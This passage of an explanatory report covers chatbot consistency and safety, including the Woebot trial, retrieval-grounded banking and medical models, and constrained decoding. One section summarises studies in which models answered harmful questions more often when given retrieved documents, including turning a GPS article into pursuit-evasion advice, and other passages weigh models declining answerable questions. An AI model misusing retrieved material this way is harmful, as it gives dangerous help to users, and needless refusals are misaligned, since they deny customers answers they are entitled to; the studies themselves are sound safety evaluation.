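*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of two versions of Woebot, a self-help app for mood and anxiety, with 160 American adults. For two weeks in autumn 2023, 81 of them used a version with generated replies and 79 used a rules-based version. Both versions asked how the user felt and what the problem was, confirmed the problem with the user, and then led an exercise such as challenging a negative thought.

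| Measure | Generative | Rules-based |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reflected accurately | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Satisfaction at the end (out of 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the app on day 3 (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Bond with the app at the end (out of 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Days active | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Conversational exchanges | 267 | 342 |

The first row shows how often users agreed when the app restated their problem and asked whether the restatement was right. One user, who had had a stressful day and felt depressed, answered "pretty much," which counted as accurate. Polite users may have agreed too easily, though this would have raised both scores. The rules-based version presumably had to fit each problem to a prepared description, so its 31% miss rate is a rough measure of how often a scripted system misreads free text. Asking for confirmation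 also let users correct the app before the exercise began.

Users were not noticeably happier with the version of the app that understood them better. The satisfaction scores are compatible with the generative version being anywhere from about 2.4 points worse to 1.4 points better, and the researchers planned no statistical tests because the trial was too small for them. The gap in understanding, 98% against 69%, is too wide to attribute to chance, even allowing for several problems coming from the same person. Participants didn't know which version they had. When asked, 66% of the generative group and 34% of the rules-based group identified theirs correctly, which would mean that about two-thirds of each group thought they had the generative one.

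After the trial, two members of the study team reviewed each of the 2,207 generated replies. None gave medical advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question, but four were still undesirable. Three of these were in Spanish, all sent to one user in a single session after the user had written in Spanish. The fourth answered a user who had said only that they were "hungover" by suggesting that drinking "can mean having a good time and creating memories". A dull prepared reply would have been better for someone using an app about low mood.

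By the rule of three, no failures in 2,207 replies is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.14%, or nearly 1,400 per million replies. The paper counts the three Spanish replies as passes in its results but calls them a "guardrail break" in its limitations section. If they were breaks, 0.14% would be the observed rate instead of the upper limit. All three came from one person, which suggests that unwanted replies cluster by user. Even no failures among 81 users would allow for problems in up to 3.6% of users.

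The generative version was also heavily scripted, so its safety record is weak evidence about the safety of an unscripted chatbot. A classifier screened each message for signs of danger before it reached the model, and another turned away off-topic messages. The model's instructions listed what not to write, and filters checked its output for harmful content, banned words and wrong formatting. Users received 2,207 generated replies, about 27 each, but averaged 267 exchanges, so most of what they read was probably prepared text.

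Woebot Health, the app's maker, employed all the authors, and its staff judged the replies. The model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which is several generations old, and newer models may do better or worse under the same filters. The trial excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, the users for whom a bad reply would be most dangerous.

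### Scripts in other health trials

The wider evidence on health chatbots slightly favours prepared answers, with many reservations. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 randomised trials of chatbots for adolescents and young adults, with 29,637 participants, and sorted the chatbots by how they produced replies. Eighteen were rule-based, ten were retrieval-based and three were generative. The retrieval-based chatbots chose replies from a database of prepared ones, much as Erica does. This differs from retrieval grounding, where the model writes the answer itself.

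Across all chatbot types, users ended up 0.35 standard deviations less distressed than the comparison groups, a small to moderate effect. Retrieval-based chatbots had the strongest and most reliable effect on depression, and rule-based chatbots had a smaller but significant one. Generative chatbots may have had a large effect on depression, but the estimate was too uncertain to be significant. They had the largest effect on overall distress.

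The ranking is weak evidence for choosing one type of chatbot over another. Feng and colleagues excluded trials that compared one chatbot with another, so the differences between types come from separate trials with different users and aims. They rated 25 of the 31 trials at high risk of bias and judged the certainty of the evidence to be low or very low. Users' comments are more useful to a designer. In ten of the trials, users complained that the chatbot was repetitive or rigid, and in six they complained that it couldn't handle open-ended or unexpected messages.

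A scripted chatbot can avoid misreading what people type by having them choose from set options instead. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested ten short conversations of this kind, written by a team led by clinical psychologists. In a trial with 285 adults in Hong Kong, the chatbot group had fewer depressive symptoms than a waiting-list group after ten days, but the groups no longer differed significantly at the one-month follow-up. The researchers suggest more personalisation and a mix of scripted and generated replies. The trial can't show that either would make the benefit last, because it had no generative group.

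### Generated replies that follow a pattern

Language models can write formulaic text even when nobody has given them a formula. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and language models reply to Reddit posts seeking support. It breaks each reply into tactics, such as paraphrasing the problem, validating the feeling or giving advice, and looks for common sequences. The typical model reply restates the problem and validates the feeling, then gives advice and information, with more reassurance between the suggestions.

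The first study tested three models. This pattern fitted 83% to 90% of their replies and 40% of replies by human writers with a psychology background. The second study used newer models and 1,000 posts. The pattern fitted 60% to 83% of the models' replies and 6% of the human replies, which were highly rated Reddit comments. Raters in the first study still found the models' replies more empathic, scoring them about 4.2 on average, against 3.7 for the human replies.

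This kind of sameness differs from a template because the order of the steps repeats, but the content refers to each person's situation and nobody has checked the facts. Still, the ratings suggest that a fixed structure doesn't have to put people off, so a clinic could approve the order and purpose of each part of a reply and let the details vary. Ratings of single replies can't show whether people would tire of the pattern over months, and Gueorguieva and colleagues expect it to become noticeable with repeated use.

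The models' pattern would be a poor one for a clinic to copy unchanged, because it leaves out questions. In the first study, only about 1% to 11% of the models' replies included a question for the person. A patient who writes "I've been dizzy since I started the tablets" could get a warm, well-organised reply with no question about how severe the dizziness is. Gueorguieva and colleagues also warn that using one pattern for every situation means ignoring some of the differences between them.

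### When to use a template

A template is safer when the firm can identify the situation from more reliable evidence than the user's phrasing, and when few answers are acceptable. For example, a mortgage account holds the balance, the charge rate and the record of overpayments, so software can fill in the reply once the customer has confirmed the question. A refusal letter needs more care because a stock reason may not meet the legal duty to give specific reasons.

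Templates also suit emergencies that the system has already recognised. Even in Woebot's generative version, when the danger classifier flagged a message, the app did not send it to the language model and instead offered the user a prepared list of helplines. The classifier flagged at least one message from 20 of the 81 people in that group, although the trial had excluded those at highest risk.

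Templated responses can be dangerous when an app fails to recognize that someone is at risk. Woebot's developers trained the classifier to look for "clear intent" to harm oneself or others, or a mention of recent action. Someone who only hints at harm may not meet that definition, and the app would then continue its exercise. The trial counted the messages the classifier flagged but not those it missed, so the clean record on generated replies doesn't show that the app noticed everyone in danger.

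The same failure is serious in a bank when a customer disputes the record that the template repeats, or has a payment due that day. A simple safeguard is to pass the conversation to a person whenever the system is about to send the same template a second time. The bank can also track how often that happens, since a rising count suggests that the library doesn't cover some question. For a clinic that has already approved its 999 advice, polishing the text further matters less than collecting the many ways patients describe a swollen tongue, including misspellings and other languages, and checking that each one brings up the right template.

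## Retrieval grounding

Retrieval grounding gives the model approved text as source material instead of sending that text straight to the customer. It can handle questions that nobody wrote a template for, as long as some document contains the answer. The drawback is that nobody at the firm reads the reply before it goes out.

Retrieval grounding is meant to keep answers factually consistent, not to make them identical, so their wording can still change from run to run. This happened at a temperature of 0.2 when the models Khatchadourian and Franco tested answered from retrieved passages.

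### From a document to an answer

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of a system that uses a 156-page German guideline on mouth cancer to answer questions. The system first splits the guideline into passages of about 400 tokens. Neighbouring passages share 64 tokens, so a short sentence on a boundary appears whole in one of them.

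How a document is split into passages affects which facts reach the model together. Suppose a lender's guide gives the 5% charge rate in one passage and the six-month rule on overpayments in the next. If the search returns only the first, the model will probably quote £4,500 to the customer who overpaid in March. The same software splits the same file identically every time, but changing the passage length or the program that reads the PDF can move every boundary.

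The system then searches in two ways. Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Embedding search uses a small model to turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. "What's the fee to pay off my mortgage?" shares few words with a passage on "early repayment charges", so keyword search may rank that passage low while embedding search ranks it near the top.

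Both rankings depend on how the customer phrases the question, and the keyword ranking also depends on the rest of the collection. Adding a hundred leaflets about car loans makes "repayment" a more common word, which can reorder the mortgage passages even though the mortgage guide hasn't changed. Many large systems save time with approximate search, which skips part of the collection and can miss the best passage. Vollmer and colleagues compare the question with every passage, which is practical for a single guideline.

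Their software merges the two rankings with a formula called reciprocal rank fusion. If passage $d$ has rank $r_1(d)$ in the keyword list and $r_2(d)$ in the embedding list, its score is

$$S(d)=\frac{1}{60+r_1(d)}+\frac{1}{60+r_2(d)}$$

A passage ranked first by keywords and third by embeddings scores 1/61 + 1/63, or 0.0323, the same as a passage ranked third by keywords and first by embeddings. Such ties are common because the formula uses only ranks. The top 20 passages go to a reranker, a model that reads the question alongside each passage and scores the match, and the best five go to the language model. If two passages tie for 20th place, only one reaches the reranker. A fixed rule, such as putting the lower document number first, ensures that the same one is chosen every time.

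A tie rule doesn't help with near-ties. If the reranker runs on a GPU, the slight score changes that batching causes could swap the fifth and sixth passages, and the model would then answer from different evidence.

The order of the passages can matter even when the same five reach the model. Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) note in *FinRAG-12B*, a paper on a question-answering model for banks, that language models attend more to the beginning and end of a long input. Sorting the passages by document and page before inserting them keeps the input the same when two of them swap ranks.

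In the last step, the model answers or abstains. Katerenchuk and colleagues tell their model to use only the numbered sources, to cite at least one in every answer, and to reply "I don't know" if none is relevant. However, a passage can be relevant without being sufficient. A passage with the 5% rate is relevant to the customer who overpaid in March, but the answer also needs the six-month rule. A lender should therefore instruct the model to check whether the passages contain everything the answer depends on.

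Documents also change. A firm can give each release of its document set a version number and remove superseded documents, since an index that holds both last year's and this year's charges can return either. If the firm stores the version number and the retrieved passages with every reply, it can later show which text the model was given. Vollmer and colleagues log every passage and consider their search fully reproducible, but they don't claim the same for text generated on a provider's servers.

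Fixed ordering and versioning don't help when the customer rewords the question. A lender can measure the effect of rewording by comparing the passages that two phrasings return, using the same overlap score as for facts. If each phrasing returns five passages and four are the same, the score is 4/6, or 67%. The test takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write anything. Questions with low scores need better documents or a standard rewording before the search.

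### A banking model trained to decline

FinRAG-12B is Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned to answer bank customers from retrieved passages. Staff at Kasisto and Backbase, which supply the model to banks, built it and wrote the paper about it. They tested it on 258 questions from three financial institutions. Each question came with five passages, most of them distractors, and some questions had no answer in the passages.

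| Model | Answer quality (1–10) | Citation quality (0–100) | F1 on answerable questions | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, before tuning | 5.70 | 80.2 | 0.964 | 4.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.72 | 70.8 | 0.900 | 20.2% |
| FinRAG-12B | 6.21 | 73.1 | 0.936 | 12.0% |

Tuning improved the answers by half a point but cut citation quality from 80.2 to 73.1. Katerenchuk and colleagues attribute the drop to the untuned model citing many passages whether or not they are relevant. This isn't fully convincing, because the automated judge had instructions to score how appropriate and accurate the citations were, so careless citing should have lowered the untuned model's score. Either the judge missed the irrelevant citations or the untuned model cited better. A bank that relies on citations to justify a figure should have someone check a sample by hand.

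The paper treats the untuned model's 4.3% refusal rate as too low and GPT-4.1's 20.2% as too high, but judging either rate requires knowing what share of the questions had no answer in the passages. The untuned model's rate could be ideal if that share were 4%, and GPT-4.1's could be if it were 20%. Katerenchuk and colleagues don't give the share, but another of their results sets a minimum. One experimental version declined 46.5% of the 258 questions, or about 120, and 39% of those refusals, about 47, were correct. So at least 47 questions, or 18%, had no answer in the passages.

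The experimental version closest to the final model declined 34 questions, 19 of them correctly. The other 15 were answerable, and it answered at least 28 that the passages could not support. GPT-4.1 declined about 52, close to the minimum of 47 unanswerable questions, so its rate alone doesn't show that it refused too often. Its lower F1 score, however, suggests that it refused some answerable questions.

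To teach the model to decline, the team trained it to reply "I don't know" to 17,795 banking questions paired with passages that were on the right topic but lacked the answer. They tested shares of such examples from 10% to 30% of the training data and settled on 22%, because above 26% the model refused too many questions it could have answered. A bank can't simply copy the 22% figure, because by the paper's own counts the 17,795 examples are 18% of all the training data and 46% of the second of its two training stages. The order of training also mattered. The version trained on the same data mixed together in one stage declined 46.5% of questions.

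More than 40 financial institutions use the system, but the main evidence from live use comes from one large American credit union. In a sample of 3,297 customer queries from May to December 2025, FinRAG-12B resolved 84.5% without passing the customer to a person, compared with 77.4% for an older model. Both models used the same search and documents, so the improvement is evidence for the new model, not for retrieval. A resolved query may still have been answered wrongly, because a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask for a person. Satisfaction rose from 59.5% to 62.9%, but the difference could be due to chance.

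### Why medical studies disagree

Tests of retrieval in medicine have found everything from large gains to losses. One study with negative results, *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B with and without retrieval on 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of American medical licensing exams. Eighteen medical students and junior doctors made 80,482 judgments about the retrieved passages and the answers.

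With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were free of factual errors fell from 68% to 62%. Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%, and its coverage of the facts an adequate answer needs fell by 5.3 percentage points. The exact size of GPT-4o's drop is uncertain because it amounts to 12 answers out of 200 and the annotators agreed only moderately about what counted as factual.

The first errors came from the search. Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages contained any information needed for an adequate answer, and for 31% of the questions, no passage did. When someone asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

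Poor passages also led the model to leave out facts it already knew. When the search found the evidence for an essential fact and Llama cited it, retrieval raised coverage of such facts from 51.9% to 57.1%. When the search missed the evidence, coverage fell from 46.7% to 39.4%. The same problem could occur in a clinic when a pregnant patient on ramipril asks about a dry cough. If all five passages are about coughs, the reply may leave out advice on pregnancy that the model might have given from memory.

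Vollmer and colleagues got much better results with a single guideline. They asked five models 50 questions about it, with and without retrieval, and had another company's model judge the answers. With retrieval, the share of answers containing invented or contradictory claims fell from 42% to 4%, and accuracy rose by 0.64 points on a five-point scale. The average answer length also fell, from 484 words to 264.

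The 42% starting point depends heavily on who rated the answers. In an earlier round, three expert reviewers found such claims in only 1.3% of the answers that Mistral Small wrote without the guideline, compared with the judge's 36%. They also found them in 7.3% of answers from a version of GPT-5 with the guideline, a higher rate than for three of the four models without it. The later comparison is better because it compares each model with itself. But the experts could tell which answers had used retrieval 98.5% of the time, so their ratings in that round weren't blind, and the judge's agreement with them doesn't rule out a shared bias.

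Search quality explains much of the gap between the two studies. Kim and colleagues searched tens of millions of passages from medical papers, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia. Vollmer and colleagues searched one document, and for 92% of questions the right material was among the top five passages. *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury* describes a similar system, which searched one curated source on liver damage from medicines. It found relevant sections for all 25 questions, and three liver specialists rated it higher than GPT-4o without retrieval.

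Retrieval helps most when the answer is in a particular document that the model doesn't know well. Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, asked 85 questions about two German guidelines on blood vessel disease. Retrieval raised GPT-4o mini's correct answers from 20.0% to 57.6% and cut its wrong ones from 32.9% to 15.3%. Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, also found a clear gain from retrieval when models wrote the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses, a task that depends on the underlying studies.

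Tests like these somewhat overstate the benefit of retrieval, because the document the model reads is often also the one used to grade its answers. Even so, *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* tested ten models on an American guideline about preventing heart infections and found that the improvement from retrieval was not statistically significant.

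Stronger models have less accuracy to gain from retrieval. Vollmer and colleagues measured a gain of 0.94 points for Mistral Small but only 0.30 for GPT-5, and the GPT-5 gain could be chance. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* covers 16 medical specialties. Retrieval helped every model in its main comparison except the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which fell from 51% to 49%. Konzmann and colleagues cite a cancer tool that reached 89% accuracy with treatment guidelines, compared with 86% for the same model without them.

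In Kim and colleagues' wider tests, adding ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.6 points on medical exam questions and 5.0 points on published clinical cases. They think strong models already know most of what is in textbooks and papers, so the passages add little and irrelevant ones can mislead. That reasoning doesn't apply to a hospital's own protocols or a patient's records, which no model could have learned in training. Invented claims also fell for strong models in Vollmer and colleagues' study, from 28% to 4% for GPT-5.

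Averages across studies hide these differences. Vollmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis with a pooled odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval, which would raise a model from 60% correct to about 67%. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* pools 15 studies and finds that augmented systems put the right diagnosis first in 52.5% of cases, against 35.4% for models alone. But its augmented systems include fine-tuned models and agents as well as retrieval, and almost all the variation between results (99.6%) reflects real differences between the studies. A hospital can't predict its likely gain from such an average, so it has to test its model with and without its own documents.

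Kim and colleagues repaired much of the damage with two changes. The model first answers from memory, and the search uses that answer as its query. A second model, trained on the annotators' judgments, then removes irrelevant passages. Together, the changes beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models they tested, though GPT-5.4 still scored 1.0 point lower than it did with no retrieval.

Both changes need care where answers have to match. The new query is generated text, so it can differ between runs, and a wrong first guess misdirects the search. In one child's case, the model first suspected a parvovirus infection, and the search then missed the evidence for ehrlichiosis, the tick-borne disease the child actually had. When the filter removed every passage, the system answered from memory, whereas a regulated firm would usually want it to abstain.

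### Retrieval and harmful requests

Retrieving documents for a model to answer from can make its answers less safe. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study from the financial data company Bloomberg, tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories in which it gave them rose from 7 to all 16. The categories include tailored financial advice, which a bank's assistant could easily end up giving.

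Harmful documents can't account for most of the rise, because 94.7% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer. With safe documents, Llama 3 8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. Some of these answers misused harmless material, for example by turning an article on how police use GPS trackers into advice on avoiding pursuit. Others drew on the model's own knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly involves plain questions, doesn't carry over well to summarising sources.

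The effect varied widely by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0.3% without retrieval to 0.7% with safe documents. Gemma 7B also looked safe, but it declined 22.2% of harmless questions, and much of its apparent safety came from using documents poorly.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested the explanation on five newer open models in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They paired 346 harmful questions with documents that contained the answer, covered the same topic without the answer, or were unrelated. Documents containing the answer produced the most harm in every model. Ministral 3 8B accurately answered 90.7% of the harmful questions when given these documents, compared with 26.0% without any documents.

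When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, the rate of harmful replies mostly stayed near its usual level. The clear exception was Qwen 2.5 7B, which would reply that the documents lacked the information and then supply it from memory. Unrelated documents gave the safest results, so a long input alone doesn't seem to cause the problem.

The later test supports part of Bloomberg's finding, but it suggests that safe documents are a risk mainly with particular models. The choice of judge may explain some of the disagreement between the studies. An and colleagues used one automated judge to assess the answers, and when Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three, the judges often disagreed. The later test covered only small open models, because its questions would have broken commercial providers' terms, and it left out requests for specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice.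 Neither study shows how a current leading model would behave with a clinic's documents.

Both studies give a firm a reason to control which documents a system can retrieve to answer a customer's question. A bank's fraud team, for example, may have a manual that explains how criminals get past payment checks. The manual is legitimate and accurate, but in the collection a customer assistant searches, it would be the kind of document that raised harm in all five models.

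A refusal can look safe when the model has only failed to find an answer in its documents. Without documents, Phi-4 refused a question about a way of causing fatal car accidents, called the request harmful and suggested where to find support. With unrelated documents, it said only that its sources were about gardening. Both replies would pass a safety test, but the second would offer no protection once someone added a relevant document. It would also be a poor reply to a patient who hints at self-harm. A health app should therefore check for danger before it searches, as Woebot did before passing a message to its model.

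### Declining too often or too rarely

A needless refusal usually delays the mortgage customer. An adviser has to look up the charge, and someone trying to complete a house sale may have to wait for the figure. An unsupported answer can cost the customer and the lender money. The customer who accepts a quotation of £4,500 will be £500 short on the day, and the lender may have to correct the figure and pay compensation.

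A patient can be harmed whether the model declines to answer or gives an unsupported answer. "I don't know" is a tolerable reply to a question about a dry cough if a nurse follows up the next day, but the same reply about a swollen tongue could delay a call to 999. An unsupported answer may be worse, for example if it tells a patient with sudden, severe dizziness to stand up slowly. Omissions are harder to notice because the rest of the reply reads well. In a blind review of 40 skin cases, Kim and colleagues found that the model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6, both with and without retrieval.

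A firm comparing two settings should ask how many more answerable questions the stricter one declines for each unsupported answer it prevents. As a rough example, in Katerenchuk and colleagues' results, a version trained only on the second-stage data declined 45 questions, 24 of them correctly, while the two-stage version declined 34, 19 of them correctly. The stricter model therefore refused six more questions that it could have answered and avoided five more unsupported answers. With so few questions, chance could account for the difference. If the ratio held, a lender would accept the stricter model whenever a wrong quotation cost more than about 1.2 times as much as a call to an adviser, although the model's answers and citations were also slightly worse.

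The right setting also differs by topic. A bank can let its assistant answer freely about branch hours, where a mistake means a wasted trip, but require it to decline any question about a charge unless it has both the rule and the customer's payment history. The bank should also keep a list of the questions the assistant declines. If forty customers in a month ask about overpaying before a house sale and get "I don't know", the bank probably needs to write a document on the subject, because loosening the setting would only give those customers unsupported answers.

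## Constrained generation

Constrained generation limits what a model can write. It suits outputs that other software acts on, such as a loan decision or a triage level. The software needs a predictable format, so the firm supplies a schema, which lists the fields a reply must contain and the values each field may hold. The reply is usually in JSON, a text format that pairs each field with its value, as in `{"decision": "approve"}`.

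### Blocking tokens

The model scores every token as usual. Before the decoder picks one, the software finds the tokens that could still lead to a permitted reply, removes all the others and rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to one. If $A$ is the set of permitted tokens and $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, the new probability is

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\in A} p_j}\ \text{ if } i \in A, \qquad q_i = 0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

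Suppose a bank's assistant reads a loan application that has no proof of income. For simplicity, treat each outcome as one token. The model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "approve", 0.25 to "decline" and 0.45 to "not enough information". If the schema allows only the first two, the probability of "approve" rises to 0.30/0.55, or about 55%. With greedy decoding, the schema changes the assistant's answer from "not enough information" to "approve" every time. Adding "not enough information" to the schema restores abstention, and the application goes to a person.

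The shorter list also makes the bank's consistency test results misleadingly high. At a temperature of 1, two unconstrained runs would agree about 36% of the time, and two runs with the two-value schema would agree about 50% of the time, even though the application still has no proof of income.

Real labels can have several tokens, so the software turns the list of labels into a map of which tokens may come next. A reply may begin with "approve", "decline" or "not". After "not", the only permitted token is "enough", and after "enough", only "information".

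Checking one step at a time can distort the result. Say the bank's list contains only "approve" and "refer to underwriter". The model gives "approve" a 30% chance and "refer" a 40% chance as the first word, but it would follow "refer" with "to fraud team" 90% of the time, so "refer to underwriter" has only a 4% chance overall. The software permits both first words and rescales "refer" to 57%. It then allows only "to underwriter" after "refer", so an outcome that had a 4% chance now occurs 57% of the time. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick explain in *The Format Tax* (2026) that an exact correction takes too much computing, though researchers have developed approximations. The bank's simplest remedy is to add "refer to fraud team" to the list.

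Diffusion language models need a different method because they fill in many positions at once. If a field takes a number, "1." and ".1" are both valid, but a model that picks the two characters separately could produce "..". *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) presents a method that chooses the text for all positions jointly. On a test of writing requests to other programs, the method raised the accuracy of the model Dream-7B from 63.9% to 71.5%, and from 22.3% to 69.0% with random sampling. It added less than 5% to the running time.

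### Do formats make models reason worse?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested five models and found that strict formats hurt reasoning. When the prompt prescribed the fields of a JSON reply, with no token blocking, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 76% to 49%, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 87% to 23%. Some of Claude's drop may be due to bad formatting, since 60% of its JSON replies were unreadable. In a separate test with the provider's JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every reply to a letter puzzle, so the reasoning came too late to help.

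Critics blamed unequal prompts. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2024 materials and found one prompt that told models to choose from "four" options but listed seven. The format instructions also changed from task to task, and some of the worked examples were unrelated to the questions.

Two papers from the spring of 2026 disagreed about the cause. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, blame the blocking. A model asked a maths question would normally start with a word such as "The", so an opening brace may have a tiny probability. Forcing a run of such unlikely tokens takes the model down a path it would rarely have chosen, and the answer at the end suffers. They tested six models on 500 competition maths problems:

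| Model | Free reply | JSON requested, no blocking | JSON requested, only valid JSON counts | JSON requested, with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

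Reddy and colleagues compare the second column with the last and conclude that blocking lowers scores by a further 9 to 28 points. But the second column counts right answers even in replies that a loan system couldn't read. The third column, from another of their tests, counts only replies that are both right and valid. By that measure, blocking matches or slightly beats a plain request for JSON in five of the six models and scores 0.4 points lower in the sixth.

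Lee and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy in structured replies mainly to the request for a format. Across six open models and three kinds of reasoning problem, average accuracy was 61.5% for free replies, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the software also blocked tokens that would break the format. Structured replies were usually shorter than free ones, by a median of 162 tokens, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most. The most likely explanation is that a model skips some of its reasoning when asked for a set format.

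The newest closed models in Lee and colleagues' tests, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format. But in one case, blocking output that would break the format caused a large drop. GPT-5.4 nano's maths accuracy fell by 59 points with XML because the model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It lost no accuracy with JSON, so a firm should test the exact format it plans to use.

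### The proof and its key assumption

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) returned to the dispute in October in *Constrained Decoding*, testing eleven open models, ten on solving problems and one on extracting answers. They kept the prompt and required format the same and changed only whether blocking was on. Output with blocking was as good as or better than free output throughout.

Their proof explains why. Fix the prompt and any reasoning the model has already written, and look only at the final answer. The probability of the right answer $Y^*$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step $t$ on the way to that answer. Blocking divides each token's probability by $Z_t$, so

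$$P_{\text{blocked}}(Y^*) = \frac{P_{\text{free}}(Y^*)}{Z_1 \times Z_2 \times \dots \times Z_T} \;\ge\; P_{\text{free}}(Y^*)$$

Each $Z_t$ is at most 1, so dividing by it can't make the right answer less likely. If the software removes any wrong token that had a nonzero probability, the right answer becomes strictly more likely. In the loan example, if "decline" is the right decision, its probability rises from 25% to 45%. If greedy decoding would have reached the right answer without the constraint, it still does, because each token in that answer was already the most likely and removing other tokens doesn't change that.

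The proof assumes that the constraint permits the right answer. If the right decision on the loan is "not enough information", the two-value schema cuts its probability from 45% to zero. A sensible-looking limit on a number can also rule out the right answer. Suppose a lender caps the early repayment charge at 5% of the current balance to stop absurd quotations. For the customer who overpaid £10,000 in March and now owes £90,000, the cap is £4,500, so the software blocks the correct charge of £5,000 and any charge it allows is wrong.

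The gains depend on how much the firm knows about the answer in advance. The largest gain from ruling out invalid answers, 17.4 points, was for Llama 3 8B on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names. All of it came from requiring exactly four letters, and none from making the model follow the format. For "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca", the model listed o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", which the constraint changed to "oyaa". On school maths problems, where the only rule was that the answer must be a whole number, Qwen3.5 9B gained 3.5 points. Some of a bank's fields are like the puzzle, such as a six-digit sort code, but a charge or a diagnosis has no fixed format that would reveal an error.

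Some of the other gains reflect strict grading. When asked for JSON, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on the maths problems without blocking and 86.7% with it. This was largely because, without blocking, the model wrapped its JSON in code fences, which counted as failure even though a short program could have stripped them.

The proof does not rule out a loss of accuracy from the format itself. When Llama 3 8B had to write its reasoning inside a JSON field, it solved 2% of the four-name puzzles even with blocking, compared with 71% when it reasoned freely and only the answer had to fit the schema. Blocking may not be the cause, but a firm that requires JSON from the first word still gets the lower accuracy.

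The result doesn't extend to constraints on the reasoning itself, because many lines of reasoning can lead to the same right answer. A rule about how to reason usually rules out some good lines of reasoning along with some bad ones, and nobody knows beforehand which it rules out more of. When Nguyen and colleagues made models begin with "Let's think step by step", it generally helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy on competition maths by 6.6 points. A clinic that forced its assistant to work through a fixed checklist before choosing a triage level would face the same uncertainty.

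### Valid forms with wrong values

Constrained generation guarantees that software can read a reply, which makes a wrong value easier to miss. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, turn 200 requests into calendar entries. The model got 91.5% of the entries right when the prompt described the format and 48% when the schema was enforced. Every entry had a valid format in both cases, and nearly all the errors under the enforced schema were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

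This seems to contradict the October proof, since enforcing a schema on replies that already follow it should change almost nothing. Something besides the blocking probably differed between the two setups, such as the prompt, the order of the fields or the spacing the schema allowed. Ray treats the model, prompt, schema and software as one system, which is the right way for a firm to test them, since any of the four could have produced the wrong meeting.

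A firm that monitors only readable replies would misjudge the effect of enforcing a schema. In Ray's larger test, of 15,000 replies from three models with fewer than two billion parameters, enforcing a schema raised the share of valid replies from 61.5% to 100% and the share of replies that were valid but wrong from 49.5% to 88.9%. These models are far weaker than any a bank would choose for loan decisions, but a model of any size can give a valid reply that is wrong. For example, a mortgage quotation of £4,500 fits a schema as well as one of £5,000.

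### Reasoning first, then a constrained answer

The common fix is to let the model reason freely and apply the schema only to the final answer. This can happen in one reply, with the software turning on the constraint partway through, or a second request can convert a finished free-form answer to the schema. Lee and colleagues found that using a second request gave significantly better results than asking for the format at once in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worse results in two. The second request roughly doubles the text the firm pays for.

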